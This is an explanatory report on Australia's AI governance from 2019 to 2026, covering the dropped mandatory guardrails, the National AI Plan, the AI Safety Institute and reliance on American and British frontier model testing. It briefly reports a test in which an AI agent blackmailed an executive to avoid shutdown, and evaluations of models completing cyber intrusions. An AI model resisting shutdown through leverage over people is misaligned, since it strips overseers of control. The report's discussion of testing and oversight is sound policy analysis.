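# Australia's AI governance and how far it follows United States testing of frontier models

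## Australian government bodies, frontier models and how they are tested

Australia's federal government manages the risks of artificial intelligence through laws, agencies and agreements. Australia uses the most capable AI models but makes none of them. Nearly all the leading developers are headquartered in the United States, as iTnews noted in *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says*. Most outside testing of their models also happens abroad, mainly at government bodies in the United States and Britain.

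That leaves the Australian government with three options, which it can combine. It can rely on foreign tests, which cost little but are available only while others choose to share them. It can run its own tests, which requires staff, computing power and access that only the developer can grant. Or it can write rules for American companies and make compliance a condition of operating in Australia. Between 2024 and the end of 2026, the government tried all three to some extent. It proposed binding duties for high-risk AI, dropped them and set up a testing institute. Then an OpenAI system got into a data portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and ministers promised a regulator.

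### Frontier models, agents and evaluations

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but Australian law has no settled definition of the term. When ministers announced the planned regulator in November 2026, they described frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". The law firm Piper Alderman pointed out in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the announcement gave no threshold for deciding which companies or models would be covered.

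Any wording of this kind is relative, so a model drops out of the class when better ones appear, even though it can still do everything it could before. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), or ASD, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, warned in April that researchers had already reproduced many of a leading model's techniques for finding software flaws with cheap open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A rule that covered only frontier models would miss these. A fixed threshold would instead catch more and more ordinary products as the technology got cheaper.

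In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech of July 2026, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy, defined AI agents as systems that can understand information, make decisions and act towards a goal "with limited supervision". An agent can log in to a database and run a query, whereas a chatbot might only explain how to do so. An agent's mistakes can therefore affect the computers of people who never used it.

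An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A capability test measures the most a model can do, and a safeguard test checks whether its refusals and filters can be bypassed. A behavioural test measures what a model tends to do under given conditions. Charlton's speech described one in which researchers engineered a scenario where an agent managed the email of a fictional company. The agent learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of trials. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before public release, while the developer can still change the model or hold it back.

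### What a hacking score shows

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network built for attack practice) where a complete attack takes 32 steps. The testers give the model initial access and a goal, let it work alone, and count the attempts that reach the end. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

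In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reported continued improvement on short hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Discussing the same work, ASD highlighted that Mythos Preview was the first model to link separate tasks into an end-to-end intrusion without human help.

The score is much weaker evidence for ranking models. If the attempts are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the true success rate is about 31 to 83 per cent for 6 successes out of 10, and about 11 to 60 per cent for 3 out of 10. Two equally good models would differ by three or more successes in roughly one in four such comparisons. The score also doesn't predict what would happen to a real company, because the range had no active defenders, no alerts and no software watching individual machines for suspicious activity. It isn't an upper limit on the model's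 ability either, because the model kept improving as the testers gave it more computing power, and they saw no plateau.

Such results also go out of date quickly, so advice based on one round of tests needs checking against the next. In April 2026, ASD concluded that existing defensive controls still effectively hindered AI attacks if organisations implemented them properly. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two newer OpenAI models had broken into a better-defended range, with no deliberately planted route in, in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. However, the testers had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting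 position than the designers had intended.

Australia also has the difficulty that its evidence is second-hand. When ASD issued its April advice, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to the American and British governments and around 50 mainly American organisations. It announced access for Australian agencies only in June, as Information Age reported in *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. ASD was therefore relying on a British test of an American model that it did not have. A May 2026 agreement, which DSIT, the British technology department, announced in *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, formalised this borrowing by committing the two countries' institutes to share information on frontier capabilities.

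Britain's access to the models rests on voluntary agreements with the developers. The Indian Express, in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, cited earlier reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was over. The British minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October 2026 that testing of the latest models was under way, but conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". An interruption to Britain's access can also interrupt Australia's supply of test results.

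### Institutes, regulators and standards bodies

Testing institutes, regulators and standards bodies have different powers, though people often confuse them. A testing institute measures models and reports what it finds. A regulator can require a company to do something and penalise it for refusing. A standards body writes technical methods, such as a procedure that lets two laboratories get comparable results from the same test. These methods are voluntary until a law or contract requires them.

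The Australian AI Safety Institute works with regulators "without being a regulator itself", according to Charlton. Some of the confusion about its role comes from the government's own wording. When Ayres and Charlton announced the Institute in November 2025, in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, they promised it the capability "to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", which sounds like enforcement. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources was more careful in the National AI Plan, the government strategy of December 2025. Its chapter *Keep Australians safe* gives the Institute the task of supporting existing regulators with independent advice. *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, an iTnews article, describes a separate regulator that would have the power to penalise AI companies and would draw on the Institute for technical expertise. That regulator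 was still a proposal in December 2026.

Separating testing from enforcement may encourage companies to share more, because the tester cannot fine them, but a tester without legal powers can examine only what they agree to share.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and also contains the government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of a Chinese model's hacking ability.

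The word "standards" has also caused confusion in Australia, where the "Australian Standards for AI" that Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced in *AI in Australia's interests* in July 2026 are planned legislation. Their first published contents covered large data centres, which would have to underwrite their own new power supply and be as water efficient as possible. In September, Walayat Hussain of the Australian Catholic University told The Straits Times, in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, that nothing in the standards yet dealt with an overseas company's agent getting into a government system. Ministers added duties for frontier developers to the plan in November.

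### The standing agencies

The National AI Plan distinguishes upstream risks, which arise from a model's capabilities and training, from downstream harms, which affect people once the model is in use. Nearly all of Australian agencies' legal powers apply to downstream harms.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources leads economy-wide AI policy. It ran the consultation on the abandoned guardrails and includes the Australian AI Safety Institute. The Institute has its own technical specialists and works with ASD and with CSIRO, the national science agency, according to the Institute's *About us* page.

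The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet coordinates work that involves several ministries. It has contained the Office of AI since 15 July 2026. According to the department's *Office of AI*, the office coordinates the design of the new AI legislation and the effort to bring AI training to Australia. Its stated tasks do not include testing models, but Rebecca Johnson, an evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times that the office should help oversee such tests.

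ASD, one of the Institute's main technical partners, gathers intelligence and defends Australian networks. It has access to frontier models, but its director-general, Abigail Bradshaw, told a parliamentary inquiry in September 2026 that this access was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". She added that ASD was learning of abnormal AI behaviour "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations", as Information Age reported in *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026).

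The Department of Home Affairs leads national security policy on AI and oversees the Protective Security Policy Framework, the security rules for government departments. The framework's *Policy Advisory* warned that frontier AI makes known flaws and old systems more dangerous. After the Medicare incident, the department ordered a stocktake of government systems, due by March 2027, to find weaknesses that AI agents could exploit. These measures bind government agencies but not AI developers. The Digital Transformation Agency's policy on responsible AI use also applies to government and not to developers. It covers how public servants use the technology and how openly agencies account for that use.

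Three regulators outside the government departments matter most for everyday harms. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner enforces privacy law. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission enforces consumer law alongside the states and territories, and a Treasury review found that buyers of AI products already have the same protections as other buyers. The eSafety Commissioner, established in 2015, oversees enforceable industry codes on online harm. It also enforces the ban on social media accounts for children under 16, as the Associated Press noted in Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*.

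Ministers plan to extend these laws. *AI Consumer safety priorities*, by Rowland, Wells and colleagues, listed a digital duty of care that would require AI companies to build in safety from the start, a second round of privacy reform, and options for dealing with AI agents that shop on a customer's behalf. A regulator can use such laws when a chatbot misleads a customer or a company mishandles personal data, but they do not require a developer in California to give Australian testers access to an unreleased model. Johnson said in September 2026, "Currently, we have no federal oversight of AI models."

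### Six questions for any testing arrangement

Governments can mean very different things when they say they test frontier models. The answers to six questions show how their testing differs, and a poor answer to one can outweigh good answers to the rest. For example, full access to a model is of little use if testers get it a month after release.

1. Whom does the arrangement cover? It might name particular companies, set a threshold of computing power or revenue, or reach anyone who offers a model to the country's residents.
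2. What do the testers examine? They can measure capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, and they can test the bare model or the finished product. The Zero Energy result describes models with their safeguards off, which is not how the public meets them.
3. When does the testing happen? Developers often use a model internally before they release it, and they update it afterwards, so a single test just before launch misses part of its life.
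4. What access do the testers get? At the low end they use the same interface as any customer. Further up, they get a version without safeguards, or the model's internal workings. An embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, can also see how staff use the model and what they have recorded about its failures.
5. What legal force does the arrangement have? A voluntary agreement lasts as long as the company, and sometimes the company's home government, wants it to. A statute can compel, if the state has some hold over a company outside its borders.
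6. What follows from a bad result? The possibilities run from a private note to the developer, through publication, to an order that delays or stops the release.

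## 2019 to 2024: from voluntary principles to proposed mandatory guardrails

In 2019 the Australian government published eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails* lists them as human, social and environmental wellbeing; human-centred values; fairness; privacy protection and security; reliability and safety; transparency and explainability; contestability, meaning people can challenge what a system does to them; and accountability. A developer could endorse all eight without running any tests, and no regulator could penalise a company for ignoring them.

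### The 2023 consultation and the two summits

From 1 June to 26 July 2023, the government asked the public how it should deal with the risks of AI, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The consultation drew more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The department's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) reports an overwhelming view that voluntary compliance with the principles was no longer enough in high-risk settings.

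Submitters pointed to gaps in existing law. Many laws presumed that humans make the decisions. Most duties fell on the business that used an AI system, although only the company that built the model might be able to fix it. The law also tended to apply after harm had occurred, when the victim might be unable to prove how an opaque system had reached its result.

In its interim response of 17 January 2024, the government accepted that existing laws did not deal adequately with the risks and that it would have to regulate, but it had not decided whether to amend those laws or take another route, according to the law firm Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI*. It then appointed a temporary AI Expert Group, including the law professors Kimberlee Weatherall, Nicolas Suzor and Jeannie Paterson. The group led the work on the detailed proposal, according to *Australian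 Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024), published by ADM+S, a research centre to which all three belong.

On 1 November 2023 Australia joined the European Union and 27 other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which affirmed that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. It also signed the Seoul Declaration from the next summit, in May 2024, as the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2024) noted. Both declarations were political statements and created no duties for companies.

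By September 2024, Britain and the United States already had testing institutes. That month, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources said the country would share research and evaluate models through an international AI safety research network. It did not promise an Australian institute, and ministers announced one only in November 2025.

### How a system would count as high-risk

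On 5 September 2024 the government published a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails, together with a voluntary standard that companies could adopt at once. It gave the public until 4 October to comment. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports that the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wanted to prevent harm before a product reached the market. It argued that AI harms can spread quickly and that nobody can predict all of them, while lawsuits are slow and costly. Australia already imposed pre-market duties for medicines and medical devices.

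Where developers and users could foresee how a system would be used, organisations would decide for themselves whether it was high-risk by considering six principles:

- harm to a person's human rights;
- harm to physical or mental health or safety;
- legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on a person, such as loss of access to housing or finance;
- harm to groups, including the collective rights of cultural groups;
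- harm to the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law;
- the severity and extent of all these harms, including how likely they were and how well existing safeguards reduced them.

The last principle had to separate serious risks from trivial ones, because almost any software can affect somebody's rights or finances. In the department's examples, software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would be high-risk, but software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not. Facial recognition that unlocks its owner's phone would not necessarily be high-risk either.

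The department offered no scale for weighing the principles, so two careful companies could have classified the same product differently. The University of Sydney asked for standard tools to rate severity, extent and likelihood, and for an evolving list of examples. The European Union and Canada had both chosen to list high-risk uses, in areas such as recruitment and law enforcement. With a list, a company can see whether its product counts as high-risk, but harmless products in the listed areas are also included, which is why the European Union exempts systems that do only narrow procedural tasks. The department asked which method people preferred, and whether Australia should ban some uses outright.

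### General-purpose models and the compute question

A general-purpose model is harder to classify because its developer can't know what people will do with it. The department defined these models as ones that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes, and proposed applying the guardrails to all of them.

That definition has no lower limit on capability, so it would have covered a small model that anyone could download as well as the most advanced ones. Yet elsewhere in the paper the department described this category as relating "only to advanced, highly-capable" models. The department asked in its consultation questions whether all general-purpose models should be covered and what might distinguish the riskier ones.

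One suggested marker was computing power, with thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOPS. The department's glossary defined FLOPS as operations per second, a measure of a computer's speed, but the European and American rules that used these numbers counted the total operations used to train a model. The department was considering a compute threshold but had not proposed one, and it named advice from a scientific panel as an alternative.

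The University of Sydney also asked whether the classification covered only the models or every product that used one. The university ran several chatbots and agents on general-purpose models and did not consider them risky enough to need legislation. The Reserve Bank of Australia, in its *Submissions Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, sought clarity on a passage that described general-purpose models as "AI systems". The department had distinguished models from systems on the same page, giving GPT-4 as an example of a model and the ChatGPT app as an example of a system. If the classification had covered every product, a library's chatbot for opening hours would have had the same legal classification as the model behind it.

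### The ten guardrails

The duties fell on developers, who design, build, train, adapt or combine models, and on deployers, who use or supply AI systems to provide a product or service. As set out by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, organisations dealing with high-risk AI would have had to:

1. Publish an accountability process covering who is responsible for the system, what training staff receive and how the organisation will comply with the rules.
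2. Run a risk management process that identifies possible harms before anyone uses the system, reduces them and keeps watching for new ones.
3. Protect the system and manage its data. This includes recording where data came from, obtaining it legally, checking it for bias and disclosing the sources.
4. Test the model or system against measurable criteria before it goes on the market, and monitor its performance afterwards.
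5. Make sure that a person can understand the system's output, oversee it and intervene. Where live supervision is impractical, somebody must be able to review and reverse a decision later.
6. Tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them and when they are dealing with an AI system, and make their best efforts to ensure that AI-generated content is detectable.
7. Give affected people a way to complain and to challenge the outcome.
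8. Share information along the supply chain. Developers explain a system's capabilities, limits and risks to deployers, who report incidents back.
9. Keep records that let outsiders check compliance, and give them to the authorities on request.
10. Complete a conformity assessment, which checks and certifies compliance with the guardrails, before the system goes on the market. Organisations would repeat it periodically and after significant changes.

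Two provisions dealt with the most capable models. Developers of general-purpose models would have had to run adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model reveal dangerous capabilities. Any organisation training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous emergent capabilities would have had to disclose the training run to the Australian government.

The department modelled the disclosure duty on President Biden's executive order of October 2023, and it pointed to testing guidelines that NIST was writing under the same order. It modelled the guardrails as a whole mainly on the European Union's AI Act and a Canadian bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. In 2024, Australia's proposals therefore followed US practice mostly on the testing and reporting of the most powerful models.

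The proposal would have given the testing duties legal force, but it left most of the testing to the companies. Developers, outside assessors or government bodies could carry out the conformity assessments, and the department acknowledged that the choice might depend on who had the expertise. Even a government assessor would have relied on the organisation's own records. The department expected developers who found severe risks to reconsider whether to go ahead, but it set no test result that would oblige them to withhold a model.

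### A hospital triage system and a chatbot model

If a software company sold a hospital a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency, the system would almost certainly count as high-risk, because a wrong ranking could delay treatment for someone in danger. The system could also discriminate. The department cited an AI-driven pulse oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, who then received too little treatment. A triage system that relied on such readings would rank those patients too low.

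A chatbot model that can answer questions on any subject has no single use to assess. The department's proposal would have applied the guardrails to it simply because it was general-purpose. The table shows how the department's draft would have divided duties in the two cases.

| Duty | Triage system | General-purpose chatbot model |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks | The developer assesses harm to patients, and the hospital assesses risks in its own emergency department. | The developer addresses all the uses it can foresee, as well as flaws in the model such as bias or security weaknesses. |
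| Check data | The developer checks the quality and origin of the patient data. The hospital does the same for data it adds. | The developer records and discloses its sources and keeps illegal material out of the training data. |
| Test | The developer measures accuracy, including for different groups of patients, and the hospital monitors the system in use. | The developer runs adversarial tests for dangerous capabilities and evaluates the model's weights, training data and architecture. |
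| Keep people in control | The developer makes the ranking open to review, and the hospital trains its nurses to question and override it. | The developer builds in measures that let the businesses using the model oversee it. |
| Inform people | The hospital tells patients that AI influences their place in the queue and handles complaints. | The developer makes it possible to label the output. The business running the chatbot tells customers that they are talking to AI. |
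| Report | The hospital reports failures to the developer. | The developer explains the model's limits to the businesses that use it. It discloses the training run to the government if the model is state of the art and potentially dangerous. |
| Assess conformity | The developer does this before the hospital uses the system. A new assessment may follow if the hospital retrains it. | The developer does this before release and again after changes that affect compliance. |

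If the hospital adapted the software to its own patients, it might have taken on a developer's duties, but the department was still asking how much adaptation should have that effect. The triage software might also have counted as a medical device. The department suggested that a new AI law could leave medical devices to their regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, as Canada's bill left them to existing law. In that case, the guardrails might not have applied directly to the triage software.

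If the software company had built its triage system on the chatbot model, it would have needed information about the model's known weaknesses from the developer to do its own risk assessment. The duty to share information was meant for such cases, but the department also wanted to protect trade secrets, so the company might still not have received everything it needed.

### The Voluntary AI Safety Standard

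The Voluntary AI Safety Standard also has ten guardrails, and the first nine closely match the mandatory proposal. In place of a conformity assessment, the tenth asks organisations to engage with the people their AI affects and evaluate their needs, with a focus on safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources explained in its *Introduction to the standard* that companies could prepare for assessments by improving their testing, transparency and record keeping.

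The two documents also had different main audiences. The department wrote the first version of the standard mostly for deployers, because they make up the majority of businesses in Australia's AI sector and had asked for the most help. It advised them to use contracts to obtain information and testing from their suppliers. A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms with an American developer, but a small clinic probably can't. The department planned to add guidance for developers in a later version.

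The standard was closer to the United States on technical practice, since the department aligned it with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, and with the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

Ed Husic, the minister responsible, said that 78 per cent of businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but that this was correct in only 29 per cent of cases, according to the law firm Clayton Utz's *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms* (2024). On average, organisations had adopted 12 of the 38 practices surveyed. These figures are a good reason to doubt that businesses can judge their own conduct, though they measure the practices adopted and not the harm caused.

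### Three legal routes

The guardrails needed a law behind them, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources offered three ways to provide one.

Under the sector route, each agency would have written the guardrails into the laws it already administered. Businesses knew those laws and their regulators, and the government could have learned as it went. But agencies might have adopted different definitions, or put the work off for lack of staff or expertise. They could have imposed pre-sale duties only where existing law already allowed them, as it does for medicines.

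A framework law would have set the definitions and guardrails in one place and left existing regulators to enforce them. Its provisions would have had no effect until Parliament amended other laws to refer to them. This approach would have made definitions consistent but left any gaps in the existing regulators' powers.

The third option was a single AI Act for the whole economy, with its own duties and an independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. Only this option would reliably have covered model developers, because its scope would not have depended on older laws written for the businesses that use models. It also carried the greatest risk of duplicating existing rules, which the department proposed to limit by letting sector laws prevail wherever they met or exceeded the new standard. Finding or creating the regulator would also have taken time and money.

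Australia imports its most capable models, so the law's reach over foreign developers mattered most. But the department did not explain how an Australian regulator would enforce an AI Act against a developer with no staff or assets in the country.

### The Senate inquiry and the Coalition's dissent

A Senate committee chaired by Labor's Tony Sheldon, with the Greens' David Shoebridge as deputy, had been studying the adoption of AI since March 2024. It delivered its final report on 26 November (Burrett, Gordon and colleagues, *Increased AI regulation?*, 2024). The majority called for dedicated legislation on high-risk uses across the whole economy, which was the AI Act option (Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2024).

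The majority wanted the Act to define high risk by principles, with a non-exhaustive list of examples that explicitly included general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind popular chatbots. This would have made tools from Meta, Google and OpenAI high-risk, as the news agency AAP's *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright ‘pirates’* reported. The committee also wanted the definition to cover AI that affects people's rights at work, and recommended that developers disclose and pay for the copyrighted works in their training data.

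The committee's two senators from the Coalition of Liberal and National parties, then in opposition, were McGrath and Reynolds. Their *Dissenting report* accepted an AI Act only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not close. They cited industry groups that pointed to the Corporations Act, the Privacy Act and consumer law as alternatives. They argued that productivity growth was already close to stagnant and that an Act would inevitably hold back private companies. They also cited forecasts that AI could create 200,000 jobs and add up to $115 billion a year to the economy.

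Their case is strongest for sectors such as finance, which already had detailed rules and regulators who knew the businesses, and weaker for companies that train general-purpose models. The senators themselves complained that Meta, Google and Amazon had given the inquiry unclear answers about their training data. Existing laws mostly regulated businesses that used general-purpose models, so amending those laws one by one might still not have made the model developers answer clearly.

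The senators also argued that robust principles would make a list of high-risk uses redundant. That may be true of a recruitment tool, whose effects an organisation can foresee. But the principles required an assessment of intended and foreseeable uses, and the department had put general-purpose models in a separate category because many of their uses are unforeseeable. Naming these models in the law would have settled whether they counted as high-risk, which the principles alone might have left open.

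McGrath and Reynolds also accused the government of doing "absolutely nothing" in the ten months since the interim response. That was an exaggeration, since the government had published the proposed guardrails and the voluntary standard in September, but no new duty had become law. The government did not table its formal reply to the committee until 1 April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026), and by then it had dropped the mandatory guardrails.

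## 2025: the guardrails dropped and the National AI Plan adopted

In January 2025 the mandatory guardrails still seemed close to becoming law. Ed Husic, the industry minister who had proposed them, said the government was in "the final stages". The journalist James Riley reported in *Husic's AI regulatory plans upended by freewheeling Trump* that the government paused the work within months, while Husic was still minister. Labor won the election that May, but Husic lost his place in the ministry because of a factional deal, according to ABC News (2026). Tim Ayres took over the industry portfolio.

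Four government sources, two of them ministers, said in August that Labor was moving away from new AI laws, according to *Division in Albanese's Caucus as Government Moves to Halt AI Legislation* (Sakkal, 2025). Ayres was working on a lighter model that relied mostly on existing rules, while Husic kept arguing for an AI Act from the backbench. Michelle Ananda-Rajah, a Labor senator who had researched the use of AI to diagnose disease, was "trenchantly opposed" to an AI Act because she thought it would stifle a local industry. The Australian Council of Trade Unions wanted a law barring AI from businesses that could not reach agreement with their workers, while business groups and the Coalition opposed binding rules. *The Australian government is backing away from its AI regulation plans* (Startup Daily, 2025) quoted Ayres's public promise of "an Australian approach".

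On 21 October the National AI Centre, the government body that helps businesses adopt AI, published its Guidance for AI Adoption. The guidance effectively replaced the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, according to *Australia introduces a national AI plan* by the law firm MinterEllison. The ten voluntary guardrails became six essential practices for both AI developers and businesses that use AI, and the centre added templates that small firms could edit. With the binding duties on hold, companies had less reason to prepare for them.

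The National AI Plan followed on 2 December and contained neither the guardrails nor an AI Act. Ayres still said the guardrails were only on hold while the government decided their future, according to the Canberra news site Region (2025).

### The Productivity Commission's case against the guardrails

The most detailed argument against the guardrails came from the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic advisory body. Its interim report in August 2025 asked the government to pause them until existing law had been reviewed for gaps (Capital Brief, *Productivity Commission calls for light touch regulation on AI*). The Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), is dated 10 December, eight days after the National AI Plan. It advised that AI-specific regulation, such as the guardrails, should be a last resort.

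The Commission did not object to the guardrails as voluntary advice, but it opposed making them compulsory for three reasons. They would have applied to every high-risk use, even where existing law already dealt with the risk. They would have treated general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, which could have covered everyday tools such as ChatGPT. They would also have regulated processes, such as testing and risk planning, without directly preventing harm. The guardrails would mostly have added costs for makers of medical devices, who already had similar obligations.

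The argument about duplication is good for medical devices but much weaker for general-purpose models. No Australian regulator required developers to test those models before release, so there was little to duplicate.

The economic evidence is also indirect. The Commission thought AI would probably raise multifactor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by more than 2.3 per cent over ten years. It put the gain at roughly $116 billion in extra GDP, with considerable uncertainty, but did not estimate how much of this gain the guardrails would have prevented. To show that regulation can stifle innovation, it relied heavily on research into the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, including a finding that the law halved the number of new apps entering the market. But a privacy law that covers most businesses is only a rough guide to the effect of testing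 duties on high-risk AI.

Some companies told the Commission that uncertainty was holding back investment. The accounting software company MYOB wanted to know the status of the guardrails, their likely timing and what would count as high-risk. The government could have answered those questions either by legislating or by abandoning the proposal.

In place of the guardrails, the Productivity Commission wanted each agency to work out how people use AI in its field, how much extra harm that could cause and whether existing law covers it. The agency would then improve enforcement or amend the law, preferably in terms that apply to any technology. A law made only for AI would come last. The Commission expected four kinds of gap:

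- AI creates a harm, or makes a rare one common. Sexual deepfakes are an example.
- A law covers the harm, but its wording may not reach AI. Reviews of consumer law and of the law on medical products both found unclear definitions of "manufacturer".
- The law applies to AI, but AI makes offences such as fraud more frequent, so regulators may need more resources or heavier penalties.
- The law applies, but nobody can easily establish who is liable.

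### Which causes are documented

On its consultation page for the guardrails, the government attributes the National AI Plan partly to feedback on the earlier proposal, as IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* pointed out. But feedback alone doesn't explain the outcome, because opinion was divided. In submissions to the Productivity Commission, the Business Council of Australia, the Tech Council and Amazon favoured delaying mandatory rules until the reviews were complete. Unions, child-safety organisations and Good Ancestors, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, opposed a delay, and many on their side wanted dedicated legislation. The position ministers adopted was much closer to that of the business groups.

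According to Sakkal's sources, the reason was that Ayres wanted to avoid red tape that might undermine the productivity agenda of the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers. The timing fits, since the Commission published its interim advice shortly before Chalmers held a national meeting on economic reform. The account is credible, but its sources are anonymous and the government did not publish the advice it acted on.

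Washington's influence on the decision to drop the guardrails is disputed. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump scrapped the Biden order that had required AI companies to share safety test results with the American government, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order*. Australia had modelled its proposed duty to disclose training runs on that order. Husic told ABC News in June 2026 that the government had "blinked in the face of Donald Trump", who was already attacking Australia's social media laws. Ayres replied that the decision had nothing to do with the Trump administration, and cited the under-16 social media ban as proof that Labor was willing to regulate large technology companies.

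Husic was the minister when the government paused the guardrails, so his account carries weight for the first months of 2025. But he was defending his own policy, and he had left the ministry before his successors settled on a replacement for the guardrails. Two other decisions from the same period give his account some support. Ransley reported in *Government’s online laws on the backburner* that the government delayed online safety reforms during uncertainty over American tariffs. It also shelved a charge on American platforms to avoid a trade clash, according to Mediaweek's *Australia pauses tech levy in attempt to avert US trade backlash*. Neither decision was about AI, so they make American pressure a plausible cause of the AI reversal but don't prove it.

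Changes abroad may also have influenced Australia's decision. The Canadian bill on which Australia had partly modelled the guardrails lapsed before Canada's 2025 election, and by December the European Union was considering later deadlines for high-risk AI under its own Act. Australian ministers who wanted to match international practice therefore had much less to match, but any effect on their reasoning is inferred from the dates.

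### The National AI Plan

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources first called its project the National AI Capability Plan and described it as a way to grow the economy and support local industry. The department's finished *National AI Plan* (2025) kept much of that purpose. It has three goals with three actions under each, and six of the nine actions concern investment, adoption, skills and public services.

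| Goal | Action | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the opportunities | 1. Build smart infrastructure | National principles for data centres, including their energy use and cooling, and a survey of available computing power |
| | 2. Back Australian AI capability | A funding round to help researchers and businesses commercialise AI, and wider access to government data |
| | 3. Attract investment | Help for large projects that need approvals |
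| Spread the benefits | 4. Scale AI adoption | Advice and training for small businesses and charities |
| | 5. Support and train Australians | Training in AI skills, and consultation with unions and employers |
| | 6. Improve public services | Generative AI tools and training for public servants |
| Keep Australians safe | 7. Mitigate harms | Enforcement of existing laws, reviews of their gaps, and the Australian AI Safety Institute |
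| | 8. Promote responsible practices | Voluntary guidance, and clearer advice on how existing laws apply |
| | 9. Partner on global norms | Joint work with other countries' institutes, and a planned technology agreement with the United States |

The department counted more than $460 million in existing funding for AI and related work, which the plan brought together. Research grants made up over $362 million of it. Another $47 million paid for graduate training, $39.9 million went to strengthening the local AI industry, including the National AI Centre, and $17 million helped small businesses adopt AI. *National AI Plan*, the release by Ayres and Charlton, separately listed $29.9 million for the Institute. By comparison, companies had announced data centre projects that could grow to more than $100 billion.

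The central decision on safety was that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. Each regulator would keep responsibility for its own field and report gaps in the law to the Institute. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources promised that the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation was needed, but set no deadline for finding the gaps and no test for deciding when a gap required a new law.

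### A biased hiring tool under existing law

Suppose a retailer buys software that ranks job applications. The supplier trained it on the retailer's past hires, most of them men, and the software learned to mark down applicants with gaps in their work history. Women are more likely to have taken time off to raise children, so fewer of them get interviews.

The Sex Discrimination Act 1984 applies to the retailer's hiring decisions however it makes them. A requirement that disadvantages women is unlawful unless the retailer proves that it is reasonable in the circumstances. A rejected applicant can complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which tries to settle the dispute. If that fails, she can seek to take the case to a federal court, which can award compensation. She doesn't have to prove that anybody intended to discriminate, which helps her when the bias comes from software.

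The Productivity Commission calls this sort of law technology-neutral. It prohibits the discrimination itself, so Parliament doesn't have to rewrite it each time employers change their tools.

The applicant's main difficulty is evidence. She may not know that software ranked her, and only the retailer or its supplier can easily show how the software treated women as a group. The abandoned guardrails would have required the retailer to tell her about the software, and their testing and record-keeping duties might have given her evidence for court. The retailer may also have trouble recovering its losses from the supplier, because a Treasury review found that consumer law might need clearer definitions to settle the obligations of each party in the AI supply chain.

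Suppose the supplier built its software on a frontier model that can also find and exploit security flaws. The legal process above starts with a person who has suffered harm and somebody who is responsible for it, so nobody can bring a complaint about a dangerous capability that has not been used. No existing regulator has the job of examining the model before its release. If a criminal later used it to break into a hospital's network, prosecutors could charge the criminal, but the developer would not have breached an Australian duty to test the model, warn the government or delay the release, because no such duty exists.

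The guardrails would have filled part of this gap. The National AI Plan instead assigns the study of these risks to the Institute, which cannot compel developers.

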